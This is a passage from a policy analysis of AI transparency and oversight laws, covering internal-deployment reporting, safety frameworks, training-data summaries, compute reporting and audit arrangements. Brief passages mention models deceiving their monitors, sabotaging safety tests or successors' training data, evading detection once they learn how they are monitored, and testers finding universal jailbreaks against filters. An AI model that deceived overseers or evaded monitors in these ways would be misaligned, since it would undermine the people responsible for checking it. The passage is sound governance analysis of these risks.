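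Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to report any theft of a frontier model, and any case outside a test in which a model deceives its monitors, even if no one has been hurt. The state would receive more false alarms, but there are so few frontier developers that it could probably handle them.

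### What to disclose about models used inside the company

From June to September, the imagined company used its best model on its own network, and the public did not know the model existed. The laws require some reporting on such use but specify little about its contents. Jacob Charnock and three colleagues at MATS, a research programme in Berkeley, tried to set out what these reports should cover in their April 2026 paper on internal deployments.

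Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that do "privileged" work, such as writing the code that trains other models, generating training data, running safety tests and maintaining the company's computer systems. Such a model could weaken a safety test or plant a flaw in its successor's training data. Most earlier papers counted a model as internal only if nobody outside the company could use it. Charnock and colleagues also include models that are on sale, which seems right, because otherwise a company could release a model to ten customers and stop reporting on its use by 1,000 of its own engineers.

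They propose 15 questions in four groups: what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has, and how it governs their use. Because answering all 15 would have real costs, they pick out four that would reveal a lot at little risk to the company:

1. Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the abilities of its in-house models differ from those of its public ones?
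3. What safeguards apply to the in-house models?
4. What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful because its answer is a number that a regulator can follow over time. In the laboratory whose AI agents propose 10,000 changes a day, an engineer can properly check 50. If all the proposals concerned its training systems and 20 engineers checked them, the answer would be 10%. A fall from 60% to 10% in a year would show the regulator that people were overseeing much less of the work, without revealing what the work was. A company could raise the figure by letting engineers approve changes at a glance, so the question also covers how they check them.

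Some of the other answers would be more sensitive. If a company revealed that it had moved half its computing from customers to its own research, rivals might rush to do the same. The paper proposes giving such figures only to regulators, or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. It recommends that companies report every 90 days and whenever in-house use changes significantly. The report would be short if little had changed and full after a big jump in model ability. The paper gives no cost estimate, but says most of the cost would probably come from setting up the system.

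Companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose. The state laws make this worse by asking for a summary of "any assessment", because a company can shorten its summary by assessing less. Requiring companies to answer fixed questions would help, because a company that had never tested whether its model could fool the monitors would have to say so.

Charnock and colleagues are too optimistic in thinking that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because their reports create a written record that others could later use against them. A company in a close race may care more about this quarter's results than about a record that hurts it only if someone obtains the evidence. Charnock and colleagues do accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider could check.

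Outside checks can find weaknesses that a developer cannot disclose because it does not know about them. David Rein, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since compared the risks from in-house use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models.

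### How detailed a framework must be

In all three states, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework. How much this achieves depends on what the company has promised. It could describe the same test in any of these ways:

- "We assess cybersecurity risks thoroughly before release."
- "Before release, we test whether the model can break into server software."
- "Before release, a team independent of the product managers spends at least 200 hours trying to make the model break into 100 test servers. If it gets into more than 20, we do not release it until the board's safety committee has approved new safeguards."

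It would be very hard to prove that a company had broken the first promise. A company could keep the second by running one weak test. An inspector could check the third by looking at the time sheets, counting the servers and reading the committee's minutes. But a company's lawyers will prefer the first promise, because each number in the third creates another way to break the law. The penalty for breaking promises therefore gives companies a reason to make vague ones, unless the state requires detail.

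Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect the level of detail, among other choices, to shape California's system for years. They call SB 53's approach "trust but verify", but the government cannot verify a framework that contains only statements like the first.

California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. The New York wording is better, though a court might not see much difference. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law, which may matter more than the wording. California's Office of Emergency Services has the narrower power to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own.

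Detailed requirements can also become outdated. Two hundred hours may be a serious effort for human testers, but a team of AI agents might do as much work in an afternoon. When models can break into all 100 servers, the test will no longer show which models are the most dangerous. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against putting the 200 hours in a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to state their own figure, since they can revise it whenever they like.

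As a reasonable minimum, the framework would state, for each severe risk, what the company measures, what result makes it act, what it then does and who decides. The company would still choose the numbers. To judge whether the framework was detailed enough, a regulator could give it to two competent auditors with the same records and ask each whether the company had complied. If they could reasonably disagree, the framework needs more detail.

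A company could still comply by choosing an easy target, such as a limit of 90 servers out of 100. But anyone could then compare its limit with a rival's, and a legislator could ask why it was so high.

The deadline for publishing changes also allows a company to rely on a weaker limit before publishing it. Suppose a model breaks into 25 servers when the company's limit is 20. The company could raise the limit to 30, release the model the same day, and publish the new framework and its reasons up to 30 days later. Until then, customers would be reading the old limit. The transparency report at release might reveal the change, but the law requires only a summary of the steps the company took. States could prevent this by requiring companies to publish a weaker limit before they rely on it.

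### Redaction and confidential filing

The usual objection to such detailed disclosure is that it helps attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that a model might read how its developer monitors it and find ways to avoid detection.

Some disclosures are more dangerous than others. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a company's limit is 20 servers out of 100, but a lot from a list of requests that its filter fails to catch. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar line between methods for training a model to behave well, which a company can usually describe in public, and the systems that catch violations, whose details it should share only in confidence. By this standard, a company can safely publish most of the details that make its framework testable.

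All three states let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, so a company may wrongly treat an embarrassing test result as a trade secret.

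Illinois partly addresses this problem, because its auditors can read the unredacted versions. But the state has a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report. If the auditor found that a company had used a trade secrecy claim to hide a failed test, and the company then redacted that finding, the state might never find out. The law would be stronger if the auditor had to tell the attorney general about any redaction that seemed unjustified.

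Confidential filing keeps dangerous details from the public but puts them in a government office, where somebody may steal them. California restricts access to reports on in-house use to staff with a specific need to know. Leaving the most sensitive material at the company and letting officials read it there would be safer. Illinois already allows companies to require auditors to read material on site.

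There is evidence that sharing such material in confidence can improve safety. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, techniques that work against a model's safeguards in general. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters. If they had published the same material, criminals could have looked for the same weaknesses.

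### How far outsiders can judge compliance

About half the evidence of how well companies have obeyed SB 53 in its first year is confidential. Researchers can read the frameworks and transparency reports but not the quarterly summaries or incident reports, and they cannot tell how many of these a company should have sent.

Readers can check in a few minutes whether a public report gives the release date and supported languages, and it doesn't take much longer to check whether a published framework covers all ten topics. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, it had designed to fit the requirements of all three states. This is good evidence that the laws influence what companies write, but an outsider cannot tell from reading the framework whether OpenAI follows it.

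Researchers have even less to read for the EU, because providers send most of their documents to the AI Office. In the best comparison so far, Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the Code were slightly more transparent than other companies. But they collected their data in 2025, before the AI Office could enforce anything, and the companies that signed may already have been more open.

California's first yearly summary will give the public its first count of incidents, but a low count will be hard to interpret. If the state reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, the year of the attack on Hugging Face, the most likely explanation will be that the definition is too narrow or that companies read it narrowly. Only someone with access to the companies' internal records could tell which.

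## Disclosure of training data and computing capacity

Much of a model's training data comes from people who have never dealt with its developer, such as newspaper publishers, photographers and members of online forums. Some want payment, and others want their work left out. The EU and California now require developers to publish descriptions of their training data. For a short time, the US federal government also tried to make companies report their largest computers.

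### The EU's template, field by field

The EU duty covers providers of all general-purpose models, including open ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form that providers must complete. The form is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, though the Commission also hopes that researchers and business customers will use it. OpenAI completed the form in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

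| Part of the form | What the provider must enter | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Provider and model | names, date of sale, any earlier model it modifies | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026, not a modification |
| 1.3 Size and type | one of three size ranges each for text, images, audio and video; languages; latest collection date | the top range for all four; many languages; some data from as late as August 2026 |
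| 2.1 Public datasets | name and link for each large one; a description of the rest | Common Crawl, without a version; a general description |
| 2.2 Private datasets | whether rightsholders licensed any; names of others if publicly known | "Other" for licensing; no names |
| 2.3 Crawled websites | crawler, its behaviour, dates, kinds of content, main domain names | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; categories of site but no domain names |
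| 2.4 User data | whether the provider used conversations with the model, or data from its other products | no to the model; yes to products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | which AI models generated it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
| 2.6 Other sources | a description | examples written by professionals and vendors |
| 3 Processing | how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | obeys websites' instructions to its crawler; filters that "may include" several methods |

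The size ranges are too wide to be very useful. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top range has no upper limit. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall in the top range. To protect trade secrets, the Commission chose wide ranges and did not ask for the proportions of the data mix.

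The entry for public datasets is harder to defend. A dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3% of the public-dataset material of any one type. OpenAI reported using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but named only the text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Naming no image, audio or video datasets is correct only if OpenAI used at least 34 of each type, because with 33 or fewer at least one must supply more than 3%. That is possible, but a reader might reasonably suspect that the list is incomplete.

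The dates for crawled websites are also puzzling. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so "March 2013" must refer either to pages that someone else collected or to the age of the pages. A hurried reader of the entry on user data might see the "no" about conversations with the model and miss the "yes" about ChatGPT on the next line. Anthropic answered yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and added that it may train on its employees' use of unreleased models.

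The most important omission is the list of domain names. The form requires providers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. A company that crawled 2 million sites would have to name 200,000, in a separate file if necessary. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. OpenAI instead described kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic did much the same, and added that its sources included addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. The companies have some excuse, because the Commission's notice refers to a list "in a summarised narrative form". But the form gives "example.com" as a model answer, which strongly suggests that providers should name individual domains rather than categories.

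### What a publisher can learn

A regional newspaper may want to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on its articles. The summary names OpenAI's crawler, which the newspaper can block in future. The newspaper can also search Common Crawl's public index for its pages. If it finds them, it still doesn't know whether OpenAI used the edition of the archive that contains them or filtered the pages out. The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular site, but this is voluntary.

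The newspaper would have to take any dispute to court with little help from the regulator, the AI Office. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the Office does not check whether a provider used particular works, and that the rightsholder must prove it did. A vague summary therefore benefits the provider, because it reveals little and leaves the newspaper without evidence.

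One possible remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), one option in a Commission consultation that closed on 3 November was a presumption, linked to the existing transparency duties, that a developer had used the content unless it could show otherwise. Other options included independent audits and new disclosure rules for web crawlers, and the Commission has not said which it prefers. The presumption would give developers a commercial reason, which they now lack, to complete the list of domains properly.

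### How the summaries score

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 checks for these summaries. One researcher scored each check as zero, a half or one, and another reviewed the scores. Important fields carry more weight. The results give one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it).

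A January 2026 search found only five documents to grade, and none came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best document, for the Swiss public-interest model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled it as an EU summary.

Far more summaries exist now. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the same project, lists 80, along with 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The top grades go to small developers, most of them with open models. As with IBM's high score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, this may be partly because they have fewer secrets to protect. The form is also easy to complete for a model trained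 only on licensed data, because the template requires very little information about licences.

A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers count optional fields as compulsory. Missing domain names are stronger evidence, because that field is compulsory. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them by accident.

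The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies without detailed summaries received one. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the same number as the total, including requests about safety. The requests may already have had an effect, since the researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, in early August, and their list now includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. But the Commission has not named the recipients, and these companies may have been preparing their summaries anyway. Getting companies to improve summaries they have already published will be harder.

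### California's twelve items

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The law has no size threshold, so it applies to a lone programmer as well as to Google. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. The summary must cover twelve items, and OpenAI's EU document indicates roughly how much extra work they require.

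| AB 2013 item | Covered by OpenAI's EU summary? |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | partly |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | briefly |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | only as the EU's wide ranges |
| 4. Types of data points | in general terms |
| 5. Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | not stated outright |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | unclear |
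| 7. Whether they include personal information | implied, since filters "reduce" it |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | no |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | in general terms |
| 10. When the data was collected | for crawled data |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | no |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | yes, with the names of three models |

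OpenAI wrote this document for a different law, so the gaps are not breaches of AB 2013. Readers would also learn little from several of the items. Any model trained on a large part of the web has learned from copyrighted text and personal information, so the answer to items 5 and 7 is nearly always yes.

Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) says the law's stated aim is to let consumers compare AI systems. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call it "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". American food labels list ingredients in order of weight, but neither California nor the EU requires training data summaries to give proportions. A summary that reads "web pages, licensed data and synthetic data" is less specific than a food label.

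Both forms would also reveal little about catastrophic risk. A developer could train a model on unpublished experiments with dangerous viruses and truthfully describe the data as "scientific text" on both.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 three days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). He did not rule that the law is constitutional (Loring, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). California can enforce the law in the meantime, though Conventus Law notes that the statute does not define "high-level",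 provide a compliance mechanism or protect trade secrets.

xAI also argues that the law is too vague to be constitutional. A ruling on that ground would affect few other laws, because the legislature could write a clearer one. The objections about trade secrets and compelled speech could limit what any state may require.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The individual web pages may be public, but the selection can be secret, much as a recipe can be secret even if anyone can buy the ingredients. A rival that learned which sources worked best could avoid months of experiments.

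One precedent favours xAI. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's additives in order of weight, so that the state could publish them. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement in 2002 as a taking of trade secrets. California's law is milder because it requires only a general description of the datasets, without a ranking.

California can cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide data. The court accepted that trade secrets are property but held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the government might publish it. By that reasoning, xAI's objection is weaker for models it has built since California passed the law in September 2024 than for older ones, which the law also covers.

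xAI has a more awkward problem in Europe. The AI Accountability Lab's list includes EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and another xAI model, and a company cannot keep as a secret what it has already published. This does not settle the matter, because items such as the date of first use appear only in California's law. But it makes it difficult to argue that any general description of the data would destroy the company's property. If California accepts descriptions as general as OpenAI's, the trade-secret objection is weak, but readers also learn very little. The objection would be much stronger against a version of the law detailed enough to help the newspaper.

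**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The level of scrutiny the court applies will probably decide the case. Under strict scrutiny, a state needs a compelling reason and must use the narrowest means, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. The most lenient test lets a state require factual statements about a product if they reasonably serve a legitimate purpose.

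According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI wants strict scrutiny of California's training data law, arguing that the law discriminates against it because of its views. The district court used the intermediate test. California, which says buyers need accurate information, wants the lenient one. xAI told the district court that consumers do not care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief against the company. xAI may be right about most consumers, since few home buyers looked up toxic releases either. But a hospital choosing between two systems might care, and a disclosure law can be useful even if few people read the disclosures.

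In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X, Elon Musk's social network, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The court treated those reports as opinions on contested subjects. Most of AB 2013 concerns plain facts, such as whether a company bought a dataset and when it collected the data, so the state has a better case this time. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, which introduces a brief from a free-speech organisation, supports the state on the ground that such laws help people make informed decisions.

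The precedent is more worrying for SB 53, because a safety framework requires a company to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, which looks much more like an opinion than the date of a dataset does. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A narrow ruling for California might not protect them, since a court could uphold AB 2013 on the ground that it only requires companies to disclose facts.

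### The American attempt to count training runs and clusters

Reports on computing power could avoid much of this dispute because they would normally go to a government office rather than the public. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required two kinds of such reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry.

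Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. This was a rare case in which a duty depended on the kind of training data.

Anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. A cluster is a set of chips in one data centre, linked closely enough to work on the same task. The order set the threshold at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, so it would have covered a cloud company that trained no models. At full speed, such a cluster reaches the threshold for a model in

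10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at its peak for long. At 40% of peak, the same run takes 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

An H100 chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10^20. In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had 100,000 running in Memphis, which comes to 9.9 × 10^19, just under the threshold. The chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, and at that speed the same cluster is far above the threshold. A reporting rule therefore has to specify the kind of arithmetic.

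A smaller cluster can also train a very large model if it runs for longer. The combined peak speed of 20,000 H100s is only a fifth of the cluster threshold, but at half that speed they would reach 10^26 operations in 117 days. Both reports were therefore useful, since one covered what a company had done and the other covered what somebody could do within weeks.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun using its powers to make developers report. In September the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule, and no equivalent federal duty appears to have replaced it. The three state laws do not require a developer to publish its training compute.

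The EU comes closest to collecting such reports now. Providers must notify the Commission of models above its threshold and record the training compute and energy used in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. Under a separate energy law, data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their power and water use each year. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, so it would almost certainly have to report, but the reports do not show how many AI chips a data centre contains or who uses them. No government is publicly known to keep a register of clusters by computing power.

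### Why clusters are easier to count than data

A cluster at the American threshold fills a large building, uses as much electricity as a small city and takes months to build. Few companies make the chips. An inspector can therefore check the owner's report against chip sales, electricity bills and planning permits. Epoch AI already tracks large data centres from satellite images.

Training data leaves much less physical evidence than computing capacity does. A trillion tokens of text fit on a few hard drives, and a company can copy or delete them in an afternoon. Data also has no natural unit of measurement. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a news report that appears on 500 websites might count once or 500 times.

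The order's reporting rule for clusters covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could put 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings, train one model across both, and report neither. A cluster's size also does not show how it is used, since the same chips might train a dangerous model in March and answer customers' questions in April. A regulator needs information from the operator to know which they are doing.

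### What cloud companies could report

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so other companies have records of how much computing they use. American law already requires banks, which hold similar records of their customers' activity, to watch for money laundering. Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and then verify the customer's identity. Since 2018 it has also had to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything that looks suspicious, and it is a crime to split a transaction to stay under the reporting threshold.

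In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule for cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their payment methods and IP addresses, and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In practice, a company would have had to check every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

The department had not completed this rule either when Trump revoked Biden's order. The government could still have continued with the identification duty, because that half of the proposal had its legal basis in Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, in his first term.

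Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud companies could keep records and verify what developers report without reading their data or code. An invoice is enough for a useful check. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for six weeks, the most computing it can do is

20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (3.63 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 operations,

or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. A regulator could compare this ceiling with the training compute the developer reported. The cloud company might report the customer's legal name and owners, the number and type of chips, the dates, and whether the customer said it was training a model.

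The banking system also shows how a reporting duty can go wrong. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 large banks and found that typically only about 4% of their suspicious-activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks face penalties for reporting too little but not for reporting too much. Cloud companies could comply more easily if their duty started at a fixed number of chips per customer. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost nearly $1 million a day, so few customers can rent that many, and the cloud company has probably already checked their finances.

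A developer could still avoid the check by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so the reports would have to go to one office that could add them up. Some cloud companies also have a stake in their customers' success. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they might be slow to report a problem unless they faced penalties of their own, as banks do. The system would also reveal little about Google, Meta or xAI, which train models on their own chips and so have no outside company billing them for computing.

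## Checking what companies say: auditors, resident examiners and whistleblowers

A cloud company's invoices can show that a developer gave a false figure for training compute, but not whether it ran its safety tests properly or left the worst results out of its report. Checking that requires reading the developer's own records or hearing from someone who has seen them, such as an auditor the developer hires, an examiner who works inside it for months, or an employee. If they report bad news, the auditor may lose the client, the examiner may lose access, and the employee may lose their job.

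### When the audited company pays

Suppose a developer pays an auditor $3 million a year to check whether it follows its safety framework. If the auditor reports that the developer skipped a test, the developer can hire another firm next year, so the auditor has a reason to stay quiet even if nobody offers a bribe. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company, so it risked losing $52 million a year if it seriously objected to the accounts.

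After Enron collapsed, Congress moved the choice of a company's auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. Congress also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required the partner in charge to hand over the audit after five years, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

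Nothing comparable binds the firms that audit AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. The company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also helps its clients adopt Claude, under a partnership from December 2025. Accenture is too large for one contract to make it dependent on Anthropic, but American rules generally forbid a financial auditor from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits.

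### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit, in which an outside firm measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

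For the plants under the new rules, the researchers:

1. assigned an auditor at random;
2. paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
3. sent technicians to repeat a sample of the auditor's measurements;
4. in the second year, paid auditors more if their figures had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

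The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between a plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest audits might have changed very little if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from who paid the auditors. It also concerned measurements that a technician can repeat. A second auditor could rerun a developer's attempt to break into 100 test servers and compare the scores, but no instrument can recheck an opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

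A central fund would cost AI companies little. A 0.1% charge on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, at its recent rate, would alone raise about $40 million a year, enough to pay 40 engineers $1 million each. Random assignment would be harder to copy because it needs several competent auditors with no ties to the developer.

### Licensed or registered verifiers

Two federal proposals differ on who may do the checking. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license independent verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one. In October 2026, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would require evaluators to register but not to hold a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main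 bill already before Congress.

A department that grants licences can demand evidence of skill and independence before a verifier starts work, and can withdraw the licence from one that approves everything. With a register, the department mainly learns who the evaluators are. If registration is easy, a developer can choose the most lenient evaluator on the list, as the Gujarat factories in effect did.

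Too few verifiers might qualify for a licence. According to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the AI EvaluatorForum, an association of organisations that test AI, has only twelve members. Many people with the right skills used to work for a frontier developer and may still own its shares. If the department licensed three verifiers and one had a conflict of interest, the developer would be left with two, and either could be too busy to start for months.

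The FRONTIER Act would reduce demand for verifiers by requiring them only for its top tier of developers. Anthropic's draft would ease the shortage by requiring less of evaluators. Reducing demand seems safer, because the top tier would include so few companies that a handful of good teams might be enough. But it would not train anyone, and a verifier's staff would have to keep up with several companies that release models every few months. Illinois has allowed for this by delaying its compulsory audits until 2028.

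Whether it licenses verifiers or registers them, the government could have a second team repeat a random sample of each verifier's work, which was the cheapest part of the Gujarat experiment. Verifiers that expect this check have a reason to be accurate.

### How resident bank examiners work

A yearly audit gives the company time to prepare. At the largest American national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency instead keeps a team of examiners at work all year. They are government employees and can ask for any record. They read loan files and internal audits, question staff, and rate the bank from 1 to 5 in areas such as capital and management. They list problems that the bank must fix, and the agency can issue a legal order if the bank does not fix them. Banks fund the examinations through a compulsory charge but cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. The ratings stay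 secret, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) measures the effect of supervision by comparing banks of similar size that received different amounts of it. The amounts differ because Federal Reserve supervisors give the most attention to the largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts, and a bank that is among the largest in one district might be only middling in another. The more closely supervised banks made safer loans and had steadier earnings, but they grew just as fast and were just as profitable. The comparison wasn't randomised, but few banks choose their home city based on how much attention examiners would give them.

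Examiners can fail in two ways that matter for AI. They can get too close to the bank. In 2009, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff deferred too much to the banks they examined. Examiners can also see a problem and not act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

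### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic compares its newest arrangement for outside evaluators to bank examination. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now has "employee-like access". According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend).

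Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. For similar reasons, the team cannot show its work even to METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes anything.

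The right to publish is an improvement on bank examination, but the arrangement is weaker in other respects. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires Anthropic to keep the team. If METR found 31 problems, it could describe them but not order anyone to fix them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He would judge the scheme by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

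The importance of the limits on publication became clearer in November, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This project had begun earlier, under separate terms. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, interviewed employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

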